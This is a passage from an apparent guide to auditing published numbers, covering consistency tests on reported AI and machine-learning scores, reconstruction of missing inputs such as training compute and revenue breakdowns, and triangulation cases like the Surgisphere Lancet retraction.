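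The exact test can catch errors that few readers would notice. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, a test set has 50 positive and 150 negative cases, and the published scores are a sensitivity of 0.8400, a specificity of 0.9400 and an accuracy of 0.9133. The sensitivity and specificity mean that the classifier got 42 positive and 141 negative cases right, or 183 out of 200, so the accuracy should be 0.9150.

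Baygin and colleagues recommend sorting the results of such checks into four classes, shown here mostly with the filter example:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Some confusion matrix gives the published values exactly | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90, accuracy 0.89, with 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests |
| Consistent within rounding | Some matrix fits, but only after allowing for rounding | 25 of 30 positive cases found, published as 0.833 |
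| Inconsistent | No matrix fits the experiment as described | The first example with an accuracy of 0.87 |
| Not assessable | The information is insufficient, or the test doesn't suit the experiment | Sensitivity 0.91, specificity 0.90, accuracy 0.90, with no counts |

The last class is important because a reviewer who applies the wrong test may report an error that doesn't exist.

### Averages over several test sets

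Auditors most often apply the wrong test because they overlook how the results were averaged. Suppose the benchmark of 250 tasks consists of 100 short tasks and 150 long ones, and the model solves 70 of the short ones and 112 of the long ones. It has solved 182 tasks in total, or 72.8%. But a developer who wants both kinds of task to count equally would average 70% and 74.7% and publish 72.3%. That score fails the GRIM test for 250 tasks, although the developer has made no mistake.

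The same problem arises with cross-validation, in which researchers divide a dataset into parts called folds, test a model on each fold after training it on the others, and usually publish the average of the scores. When the folds contain different numbers of positive cases, the average sensitivity is no longer total true positives divided by total positive cases. In Baygin and colleagues' example, averages over five folds implied that 21.3% of cases were positive when the true figure was 20%. The package mlscorecheck wrongly flagged the scores as inconsistent when set to treat them as results from one pooled test set, but accepted them when set to treat them as averages.

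Testing averages properly is much harder, because each fold has its own confusion matrix. With five folds of about 10 positive and 10 negative cases each, there are roughly 10 billion combinations, and real datasets are usually larger. Fazekas and Kovács therefore use integer linear programming, a method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. For average sensitivity over k folds, the condition is

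published value − ε ≤ (1/k) × (TP₁/P₁ + TP₂/P₂ + … + TPₖ/Pₖ) ≤ published value + ε

where TP₁ is the unknown number of true positives in the first fold, P₁ is the number of positive cases in that fold, and ε is the largest possible rounding error. The solver can rule out large groups of combinations at once, and either finds a set of whole numbers that meets all the conditions or proves that none exists.

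The method works only when the unknown counts appear in simple sums. It therefore works for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the average of the last two, but not for precision, whose denominator also contains unknown counts. If the authors don't say how they divided the data, the reviewer can sometimes test every possible division, and if it's unclear whether they pooled or averaged their results, the reviewer can test both. The scores are inconsistent only if they fail under every version tested.

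Fazekas and Kovács applied this to a paper on predicting premature births from electrical signals in the womb. The dataset had 38 positive and 262 negative records, so 13% were positive. The paper reported an average accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 over five folds. With these scores, the simple formula implies that 48% of the records were positive. Because the scores are averages, this mismatch is only grounds for suspicion, but the full test showed that none of the 918 possible ways of dividing the records into folds could have produced them.

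The paper also mentioned that its authors had created artificial records to raise the number of positive cases to 244. With 244 positive and 262 negative records (48% positive), the solver found a division that fits the published scores. This suggests that the authors added the artificial records before dividing the data. The model would then have trained on near-copies of its test records, which would explain its high scores. The division the solver found is odd, with a single negative record in one fold, so it shows only that this explanation is possible. An earlier team provided better evidence when it rebuilt the methods of 11 papers on the subject, including this one, and reached the same conclusion.

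Consistency tests can also show which of two undisclosed methods a paper used. Programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina classify every pixel as vessel or background. The retina appears as a disc, and the pixels outside it, about 30% of the photograph, are obviously background. Counting those pixels raises accuracy and specificity, but few papers said whether they were counted. Kovács and Fazekas tested the scores in 100 papers under both assumptions. About 30% of the scores fitted neither, and the rest fitted only one. Researchers had been ranking programs by scores that weren't comparable, even though the programs were tested on the same images.

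### How common inconsistencies were in 2019

The best-known survey of such errors in machine learning covers one narrow field, predicting which parts of a program contain faults. In *A Systematic Review of Unsupervised Learning Techniques for Software Defect Prediction*, Li, Shepperd and Guo (2019) collected 2,456 results from 49 papers published between 2000 and early 2018, and tried to reconstruct the confusion matrix behind each one. The papers gave too little information to do this for 823 results, about a third. Among the other 1,633 results, 262 (16%) were inconsistent.

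In 171 of these cases, a recomputed value fell outside its possible range. In another 60, the share of faulty components implied by the scores differed from the stated share by more than 10 percentage points. One paper described a dataset with 134 bugs, but its results accounted for only 61.

*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same papers and also checks whether researchers who ran many statistical tests adjusted for the greater risk of a false positive. It reports errors of one kind or the other in 22 of the 49 papers. Its text gives 823 uncheckable results, but one of its tables gives 715. Both versions add up to 2,456, so we can't tell from the total which is right, although Li and colleagues' figures support 823. The discrepancy makes little difference, because using 715 would lower the error rate among checkable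 results only from 16% to 15%.

Another reason the 16% may be too high is that at least 2,210 of the results came from cross-validation. Fazekas and Kovács warn that DConfusion, the method behind the survey, can raise false alarms because it ignores averaging. Li and colleagues allowed generous margins for rounding, which would have prevented some false alarms but probably not all. On the other hand, the tests could detect only certain kinds of error, so they may have missed others. The survey also covers one field and predates today's language models, so the 16% is not a good estimate of the error rate in current AI evaluations.

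### What a pass or a failure means

A failed test shows that the numbers are inconsistent with the description of the experiment, but not why. When Fazekas and Kovács examined ten highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions, seven gave enough information to test. Two of those had no inconsistencies, three had a handful that might have been typing errors, and two had more serious problems. In one of the last two, the authors had used an unusual weighted average that made their "sensitivity" identical to accuracy. This explained the inconsistency, but also meant nobody could compare the score with other papers' sensitivities.

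Crone and Green stress that anomalies alone are not enough to conclude that anyone committed misconduct. A reviewer should therefore state the assumptions along with the result, as in "A score of 71.3% is impossible if the model answered each of the 198 questions once and the developer counted them all." The developer can then correct either the score or the description.

Passing the tests in this section is weak evidence that a result is true. Someone who invents a result of 190 solved tasks out of 250 and publishes it as 76.0% will pass them all. A developer who reports only the best of ten runs, or whose model was trained on the answers, will also pass. Detecting these problems requires evidence from outside the report.

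AI models can now do much of the searching for inconsistencies. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers built a checker with GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 machine learning papers. Human experts examined 316 of the apparent mistakes it found in published papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. By the GRIM calculation, they must have confirmed 263, so about one in six was a false alarm. A reviewer should therefore redo the arithmetic before reporting anything the checker finds.

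For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and together they found 93. All the systems missed the other seven, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An automated check therefore cannot replace a table of inputs.

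## Reconstructing missing inputs from published totals

Reconstruction means working backwards from published totals to the unpublished inputs that could have produced them. It can use the same equations that expose an impossible score. Occasionally only one set of values is consistent with everything published, but usually many are, and together they make up the feasible set.

The reviewer first writes down the accounting identities, equations that are true by definition, such as "tasks solved = easy tasks solved + hard tasks solved" or "subscription revenue = subscribers × price". The reviewer then adds the known limits: counts are non-negative whole numbers, a model can't solve more tasks than the benchmark contains, and the true value behind each published figure lies within its rounding interval. Finally, the reviewer finds the lowest and highest values of the missing input that satisfy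 all of these conditions. If the two are equal, that is the missing number. If they differ, the result is a range, and nothing published makes its midpoint more likely than its ends.

### Working out a missing benchmark score

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 62% of 500 tasks, and 70% of the 400 easier ones, but gives no score for the other 100. The model solved 310 tasks overall and 280 of the easier ones, so it solved 30 of the 100 harder ones, or 30%.

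Rounding makes the answer less exact. A score of 62% could mean 308 to 312 solved tasks, and 70% could mean 278 to 282, so the model solved between 26% and 34% of the hard tasks. (The count of 282 is exactly 70.5%, so it fits only if the developer's software rounds halves to the even digit.) If the developer had published 62.0% and 70.0%, only 310 and 280 would fit, and the answer would be 30%.

Without the score on the easier tasks, an overall 62% reveals nothing about the hard ones. The model could have solved 310 easier tasks and no hard ones, or all 100 hard tasks and 210 easier ones. A very high overall score is more informative. A model that solved 450 tasks, or 90%, can have solved at most 400 easier ones, so it must have solved at least 50% of the hard ones. In general:

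fewest hard tasks solved = the larger of 0 and (S − E)

most hard tasks solved = the smaller of H and S

where S is the total number of tasks solved, E is the number of easier tasks and H is the number of hard tasks.

The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published bounds of this kind in *An Alternative to Ecological Correlation* (1953). They wanted to know how two characteristics were related in individuals, but had only separate counts of each characteristic by area. They pointed out that counts for small areas give tighter bounds than counts for a whole city. Similarly, scores for parts of a benchmark give tighter bounds than a single overall score. Suppose the 500 tasks came from two sources, each with 200 easier and 50 hard tasks, and the developer published a score of 96% for one source and 28% for the other. The model still solved 310 tasks in total, but we now know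 that 240 of them came from the first source. At most 200 of those 240 were easier tasks, so at least 40 were hard. The possible score on all 100 hard tasks therefore narrows from 0–100% to 40–100%.

Assumptions can narrow the range further. The economist Charles Manski developed a general theory of such problems, called partial identification. The researcher first finds what the data alone imply, then adds assumptions one at a time. If the reviewer assumes that the model did no better on hard tasks than on easier ones from the same source, it solved at most 48 hard tasks from the first source and 14 from the second, which narrows the range to 40–62%. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, so the reviewer should publish both ranges and state the assumption behind the narrower one. That assumption could easily be wrong if the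 benchmark's makers defined "hard" by how long a task takes a person.

When several inputs are missing, their possible ranges depend on each other. Suppose the 100 hard tasks in the original example included 60 hard and 40 very hard ones, and the model solved 30 of the 100. It could have solved between 0 and 30 tasks in each group, but the two counts must add up to 30. A reviewer who reports the maximum for both groups as a single result implies that the model solved 60 tasks, which is impossible.

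### Estimating the inside of a table

Sometimes a developer publishes two breakdowns of the same results but not the counts for each combination of categories. Suppose a benchmark has 300 easier and 50 hard tasks in Python, and 100 easier and 50 hard tasks in other languages. One chart shows that the model solved 280 easier and 30 hard tasks, and another shows that 230 of the solved tasks were in Python and 80 were in other languages. The number of hard Python tasks it solved could be anything from 0 to 30.

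Iterative proportional fitting gives a single estimate. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan introduced it in 1940 to adjust census samples to match known totals. The reviewer starts with a guess for every cell of the table, called a seed, and multiplies each row by whatever number makes it add up to the published row total. The columns then usually don't add up to their published totals, so the reviewer rescales them, then the rows again, and repeats until both match.

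The estimate depends on the seed. If every cell starts with the same number, the method treats difficulty and language as unrelated and estimates that the model solved about 22 hard Python tasks. Suppose a rival developer has published a full table in which its model solved 180 easier and 10 hard Python tasks, and 60 easier and 20 hard tasks in other languages. With that table as the seed, the estimate converges to about 11.

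Both estimates fit every published total exactly, so the fit is no evidence for either. The method keeps the seed's odds ratio, which measures how strongly the rows and columns are associated, so it assumes that the two models had the same pattern of strengths. A reviewer can use the method to fill in a table that a later calculation needs, but should report the estimate with the range from 0 to 30.

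### Rebuilding individual answers from an average

A mean and a standard deviation can also reveal a good deal about the individual answers behind them. Suppose ten experts rate a model's advice from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent), and the developer reports a mean of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 1.15. There are 55 combinations of ratings with a mean of 3.00, but only five also have the right standard deviation:

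| Gave 1 | Gave 2 | Gave 3 | Gave 4 | Gave 5 | Gave 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The reviewer can't tell which of these is real, but doesn't always need to. If the developer also wrote that most of the experts rated the advice 4 or 5, that would be false, because at most five of the ten did.

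*Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018) introduced SPRITE, a method that automates the search for datasets matching a published mean and standard deviation. The user enters these two figures, the sample size and the ends of the scale. The program starts with a random set of answers that has the right mean, then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, which changes the spread but not the mean, until the standard deviation matches. Repeating this from new starting points produces a collection of possible datasets.

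SPRITE samples the possible datasets and may miss some, so a failed search doesn't prove that no matching dataset exists. CORVIDS, which Wilner, Wood and Simons introduced in *Complete recovery of values in Diophantine systems* (2018), is better for proving this because it finds every solution by solving a set of equations in whole numbers. But the number of solutions grows quickly with the sample size and the length of the scale, so CORVIDS is practical mainly for small samples. With either program, the reviewer shouldn't treat the most frequent pattern as the most probable one. For example, if four of the five rows above had shown one expert giving a 5, that would not have meant an 80% chance that one expert did.

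### When many totals nearly determine the data

Each additional total rules out some possible datasets, and enough totals leave only the real one. Suppose a model solved 181 of a benchmark's 250 tasks, and the benchmark's developer later drops one named task as faulty and publishes a new score of 72.7% for the same run. Comparing the two totals shows that the model failed the dropped task, because 181 out of 249 is 72.7%, while 180 out of 249 is 72.3%.

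The US Census Bureau tested how well individual records could be reconstructed from its published tables. For the 2010 census, it had published more than 150 billion statistics about roughly 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person. Many were for individual census blocks, which can have a single resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd and colleagues took 34 of the 180 sets of tables and turned each published count into an equation about the people in a block. A solver then searched for lists of residents, with their sex, age, race and ethnicity, that satisfied all the equations.

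The published data alone were enough to prove that every record had been reconstructed perfectly in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. In an earlier version of the experiment, the Census Bureau had checked its reconstruction against the confidential records. Ruggles and Van Riper (2022), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, argued that random guessing would have produced many of the same matches. That objection is much weaker for blocks where the published data allow only one possible list of residents.

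Even a perfect reconstruction recovers only the data the publisher tabulated. Before making its tables, the Bureau swapped some households between locations to protect privacy, so the reconstructed records include the swaps. Similarly, a reviewer who reconstructs a benchmark's task-level results will reproduce any marking errors the developer made.

AI developers rarely publish anything like 500 statistics per record, so reviewers can usually expect to recover only a range of possible values for the missing inputs. But if a developer withholds task-level results to protect users' data, publishing detailed breakdowns can still reveal that data.

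### Estimating training compute

Many of the quantities reviewers want to reconstruct are physical or economic, so the identities contain measured rates as well as counts. One of the most common is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills gaps in its database of AI models, gives two main methods. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues had set out the same two in earlier work. The hardware method uses the formula

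training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × training time

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves. Chips sometimes wait for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical utilization for large training runs.

Suppose a developer trained a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as fast as Nvidia's H100 chip in a common number format. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. At 35% utilization, the training compute was about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

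The inputs are seldom so exact. Suppose the reviewer knows only that there were 80,000 to 120,000 chips, that training lasted 75 to 105 days, and that utilization was somewhere in the typical range. The lowest values give 1.6 × 10²⁶ and the highest give 5.4 × 10²⁶, but all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and each range is a 90% interval, the combined 90% interval is roughly 2.0 to 4.2 × 10²⁶. The errors may not be independent, however, since the number of chips and the length of the run may come from the same news report.

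An unreported number format can affect a compute estimate more than all of the factors above. Chips run faster with less precise numbers, so their peak speed depends on the format. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for one week on one chip. The hardware and training time are known, but missing details about the chip's arithmetic could change the estimate by a factor of four.

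The other method counts operations directly. For the type of model behind most chatbots, the rule of thumb is

training compute = 6 × parameters × words or word fragments in the training data × passes through the data

where parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Epoch AI prefers this method when the details are available because it doesn't require a guess about utilization. Using both is better still. If the developer in the example had disclosed 2 trillion parameters and a single pass through 15 to 20 trillion word fragments, the rule would give 1.8 to 2.4 × 10²⁶. This lies within the wider hardware range, so the two agree, and the reviewer can adopt the narrower one. If the ranges hadn't overlapped, at least one input would have been wrong.

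When Epoch AI knows neither a model's hardware nor its design, it may estimate the model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. It warns that such estimates shouldn't be used to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Anyone auditing a claim about compute and capability should therefore check how the author obtained the compute figures.

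Each entry in the database has a confidence label. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3 (a 90% interval), "likely" means a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of 31. Epoch AI's GPT-4 figure, which uses secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, is labeled speculative.

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The invented model exceeds it for every combination of inputs in the ranges given earlier. With the central values for chips and time, the model would fall below the threshold only if utilization were under 13%, which is far from typical. A reviewer could therefore say with some confidence that the model had passed the law's threshold,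 even though the exact figure is uncertain.

Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity in the same way. OpenAI disclosed that its computing fleet had about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, and other equipment in a modern data centre adds about 8%, so each chip accounts for about 1,380 watts. A fleet made up entirely of H100s would therefore have about 1.4 million chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. This estimate is higher, presumably because newer chips do more computation per watt. The interval for Google DeepMind is much wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses. The two intervals overlap too much to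 determine which laboratory had more capacity.

### From more code to faster research

Thomas Kwa of METR used an economic model to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. The published input came from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Another passage in the article gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would include the first year of rapid growth. Kwa used 2021–2024, which matches the 2024 baseline because output per engineer was constant over those years.

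Kwa (2026) wanted to know how many times faster researchers would have to do all their work, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. Coding is only part of the job, so the answer should be less than eight. In the simplest model,

speedup = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set β at one half, roughly the median of what people suggested when asked, and assumed that AI gave no help with anything except code. The speedup is then the square root of 8, or 2.83.

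The simple model assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. If each is nearly useless without the other, like left and right shoes, a large increase in code alone is worth little. If one can replace the other, it is worth a lot. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low in the first case and high in the second, and equals 1 in the simple model. Nobody outside Anthropic knows its value, so Kwa tried several:

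| σ | Speedup in an hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In every row, researchers produce exactly eight times as much code. When σ is low, they need little extra code and move their time to other work, so only an enormous speedup in coding could explain the increase. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The effects almost cancel out, partly by luck, because the cancellation is closest when output has risen about 7.4 times. Kwa also ruled out very low values of σ, since it is hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding. The range is a feasible set, as in the benchmark example, and publishing the current share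 of time spent coding would narrow it to a single row.

However, the result is robust only to σ and is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa kept at 0.5 for simplicity while admitting substantial uncertainty about it. The simple model gives a speedup of 1.7 at a β of 0.25 and 4.3 at a β of 0.7. The speedup reaches twofold at a β of one third, because the cube root of 8 is 2. A third doesn't seem an absurd guess for people whose job also includes planning experiments, reading and talking to colleagues.

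The figure of eight is also open to doubt. With β at one half, the speedup falls below two if useful code has risen less than fourfold, which would be the case if just over half of the code now written were padding. AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Using that estimate, and allowing for AI to speed up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa got a speedup of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a web page for monitoring a single project, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

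Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, found a twofold speedup plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times and the argument no longer holds. Kwa's formula would then give a speedup of only 1.6. Kwa replied in the text that output rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so wordiness can't explain most of the later growth. This is a good answer to the objection about wordiness but not to the one about low-value code, because making code easier to produce could lead people to write more code of little value.

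Kwa concluded that the speedup was probably above two, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. That seems too confident, because the estimate depends heavily on β and on the value of the new code. However, Kwa also assumed that AI doesn't help with other work, which lowers the estimate. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, the simple model would give 3.2.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent gave a higher figure, estimating that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. The company's code output was then about 5.8 times the baseline, which gives a speedup of 2.4 in Kwa's simple model. For the model to give a speedup of four, AI would also have had to make the non-coding half of the job about 2.8 times faster. The poll and the model may also measure different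 things. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that it was unclear what Anthropic meant by the figure.

Anthropic could settle some of this without releasing any code. It could publish how its researchers divide their time, or it could take samples of old and new code, strip each to the minimum that still works, and report how much shorter each sample becomes.

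### Reconstructions that later facts tested

Reviewers can sometimes compare a reconstruction with facts that come out later. In June 2024, after reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $3.4 billion, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated how much came from each product:

| Product | Subscribers or seats | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | 7.7 million | $1.9 billion |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 1.2 million | $714 million |
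| Access for software developers (the API) | not applicable | $510 million |
| ChatGPT Team | 980,000 | $290 million |

The parts add up to the $3.41 billion total, and the revenue per Plus subscriber comes to about $20.60 a month, close to the $20 price. But many other ways of splitting the revenue would also have added up to the total.

Three months later, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI's Financials*, a leaked email from OpenAI's chief operating officer put Plus at more than 10 million subscribers and the higher-priced plans at 1 million. FutureSearch judged that its estimates for Plus and the API had been accurate, that its figure for Enterprise was probably too high, and that Team had really had about 100,000 subscribers. It deserves credit for publishing such a large error. (It gives its original Team estimate as 900,000, although the earlier figure was 980,000.)

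The accounting identity shows that this verdict can't be entirely right, because when the total is fixed, overestimating one part means underestimating another. At FutureSearch's implied price, 100,000 Team seats would bring in about $30 million, not $290 million. If the total was $3.4 billion, the missing $260 million must have come from elsewhere, and it can't have been Enterprise if that estimate was also too high. About a million more Plus subscribers would make up the difference, putting Plus at roughly 8.8 million in June, which fits well with more than 10 million in September.

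A later FutureSearch estimate was less accurate. It put ChatGPT's paid subscribers at 27 million for April 2025. *ChatGPT Revenue Surges 30%—in Just Three Months*, by Palazzolo and Efrati, reported that an OpenAI spokesperson gave the figure as 20 million, up from 15.5 million at the end of 2024. The estimate was therefore 35% too high. The error in growth was much larger, because the estimate implied a gain of 11.5 million subscribers since the end of 2024 rather than 4.5 million.

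FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) contains enough information to have raised doubts at the time about a figure of 27 million subscribers for April. It describes ChatGPT's growth as about 200% a year, which means tripling. At that rate, 15.5 million subscribers in January would become 20.4 million in April, almost exactly the reported number. Reaching 27 million would have required growth of about 800% a year. The report also mentions a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about gaining a million users in an hour, but users aren't necessarily subscribers. It lists 7.7 million subscribers for June 2024 alongside reported figures, without noting that this number was FutureSearch's own reconstruction. An auditor who traced the number to its source would label it an estimate and would not count its agreement with the growth curve as independent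 support.

A published total can be calculated correctly and still not mean what readers assume. On 29 September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the reported figure was $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributed the difference to sales through partners such as cloud providers. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure counted those sales in full because investors had wanted a number comparable with Anthropic's. According to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters source also said that OpenAI had told investors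 the September figure was almost $50 billion.

If the accounting change explains the whole difference between the two figures, partners kept about $20 billion a year of what customers paid. The total that customers paid through partners must then be between $20 billion and the full $70 billion. It would be $25 billion if partners kept 80% of each sale, which FutureSearch suggested in 2025 as a possible upper limit for Microsoft's share, and $50 billion if they kept 40%.

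The correction also leaves OpenAI's growth rate uncertain. Axios had reported that the company's annualized revenue had risen more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, which implies a starting figure of at most $41 billion. If that figure also counted partner sales in full, and those sales made up a similar share of the total, revenue under OpenAI's own accounting rose from about $29 billion to $50 billion, again by about 70%. If the starting figure already used OpenAI's own accounting, revenue rose only 22%. A note that FutureSearch added to its old forecast in June 2026 put OpenAI's annualized revenue at roughly $25 billion. That is much closer to $29 billion than to $41 billion, so revenue probably did grow by about 70%, even though the reported total was misleading.

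## Testing a claim against independent evidence

Consistency tests and reconstructions rely on numbers the author chose to publish, so they can't catch false numbers that are consistent with each other. Triangulation sometimes can, because it tests a claim against evidence its author does not control.

The reviewer assumes the claim is true and works out what else would have to be true. Suppose the company in the invented revenue forecast says it grew by 60% last year, to $10 billion. Its customers must then have paid about $3.75 billion more than the year before. Some of that money should show up in other organisations' records, such as the accounts of cloud providers that resell the company's models, or the filings that some countries require from a foreign company's local subsidiary. A good prediction would probably fail if the claim were false. Growth in the company's workforce would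 be a poor one, because the company would probably be hiring even if its revenue had grown by only 30%.

The source must also be independent. Ten news reports of the same press release amount to one source, and the company wrote it.

Before looking at the evidence, the reviewer should decide how large a difference would count as a contradiction, since it is easy to explain away a mismatch afterwards or to make too much of a small one. Suppose a second team plans to rerun the invented benchmark of 250 tasks, on which the developer reported 72.4%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or 4.0. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points. If the second team gets 68%, the scores agree well enough, but 64% would need another explanation. (This threshold is generous, because both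 teams use the same tasks and so neither can be luckier in which tasks it gets.)

### Five hospitals with more deaths than their country

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 hospital patients with Covid-19 on six continents. It linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to a higher risk of death and heart arrhythmias. According to MORU, a tropical medicine research unit, the UK regulator immediately paused enrolment in one trial of the drugs, and the World Health Organization halted part of another.

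The data came from Surgisphere, a US company that said it collected patient records electronically from hospitals. Its agreements with the hospitals supposedly prevented it from naming them or their countries, so the paper gave figures only by continent. The figures for Australia could still be compared with a national death count. The Guardian's *Questions raised over hydroxychloroquine study which caused WHO to halt trials* reported that the Australian data covered five hospitals, 600 patients and 73 deaths up to 21 April. The Spectator Australia put the country's total Covid-19 deaths by that date at 71, although accounts of the official total differ slightly.

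A short delay in official reporting could explain a gap of two deaths, but it is much harder to explain how every death in the country could have occurred at just five hospitals. Surgisphere said it had mistakenly put an Asian hospital in the Australian group, and *The Lancet* corrected the number of Australian patients to 63. The corrected figures no longer contradicted the official total.

But even after the correction, the claim still implied that some Australian hospitals had sent Surgisphere their records. StatsChat (2020), a statistics blog, explained that Australia was the best place to check this because its outbreak was small and its population is concentrated in a few cities. A handful of phone calls would therefore cover most of the hospitals that could have taken part. Guardian journalists called five hospitals in Melbourne and two in Sydney, and the hospitals denied supplying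 data.

More than 140 scientists and doctors had meanwhile written to *The Lancet* about other oddities, such as doses above the recommended maximum and the lack of any real difference between continents. The Canary's *Lancet expresses concern over hydroxychloroquine paper* (2020) reported that the editors published an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, on 2 June. By then, the authors who had no ties to Surgisphere had commissioned an independent audit of its data. They could not complete the audit, according to LabOnline's *Controversial hydroxychloroquine study retracted*, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publishing it. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted an earlier paper that three of the same authors had based on Surgisphere's data.

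The death count gave people a good reason to demand the data, though it did not prove that the database was false. The paper was retracted because nobody could get the data audited. Reviewers can use the same method on other global claims by looking for the smallest part of the claim that has good official records. For example, an outsider can hardly check how many people use a chatbot worldwide, but a figure for one small country with a reliable national survey may be easy to test.

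### Could the data exist?

Sometimes an author describes a dataset too vaguely for a reviewer to compare it with any official total. The reviewer can still ask where the data came from, who held them and how the author got them.

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about an AI tool at an unnamed US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data*, the paper reported that researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. Such figures are very useful for forecasting how much AI will speed up research. The paper had not appeared in a refereed journal, but other researchers were already discussing it widely.

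Critics doubted that any company matched the description. It would have needed to employ over a thousand materials researchers, adopt a very new kind of tool early, assign it to them at random, and give detailed records of their work to a student near the start of a doctorate. A company could meet all these conditions, but each one reduces the number of candidates.

The claim about patents could also be checked against public records. US patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so a large rise at a company of that size should eventually appear in the patent office's records. An outsider could list the few companies big enough to qualify and check each one's filings. Finding no rise at any of them would be strong evidence against the study, but finding one would not confirm it, since companies file more patents for many reasons.

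The prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the paper when it appeared. Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study* reports that they withdrew their support after a computer scientist outside the university raised concerns. MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025 and published a statement on 16 May. In MIT Economics' *Assuring an accurate research record*, Acemoglu and Autor said that they had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT also called for the paper's withdrawal.

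MIT did not publish its review's findings, citing student privacy law and its own policy, so readers know that the university doesn't trust the data, but not exactly why. Forecasters should therefore remove the 44% figure from their calculations, along with figures from later papers that relied on it. A reviewer would need to know more before saying publicly how the data came about.

For more than three months between the start of the review and the statement, the missing provenance was the only sign of trouble an ordinary reader had. A claim can be checked even when the company stays anonymous to the public. The company could have confirmed privately to a journal editor that it had run the experiment and supplied the records.

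### Running the test again

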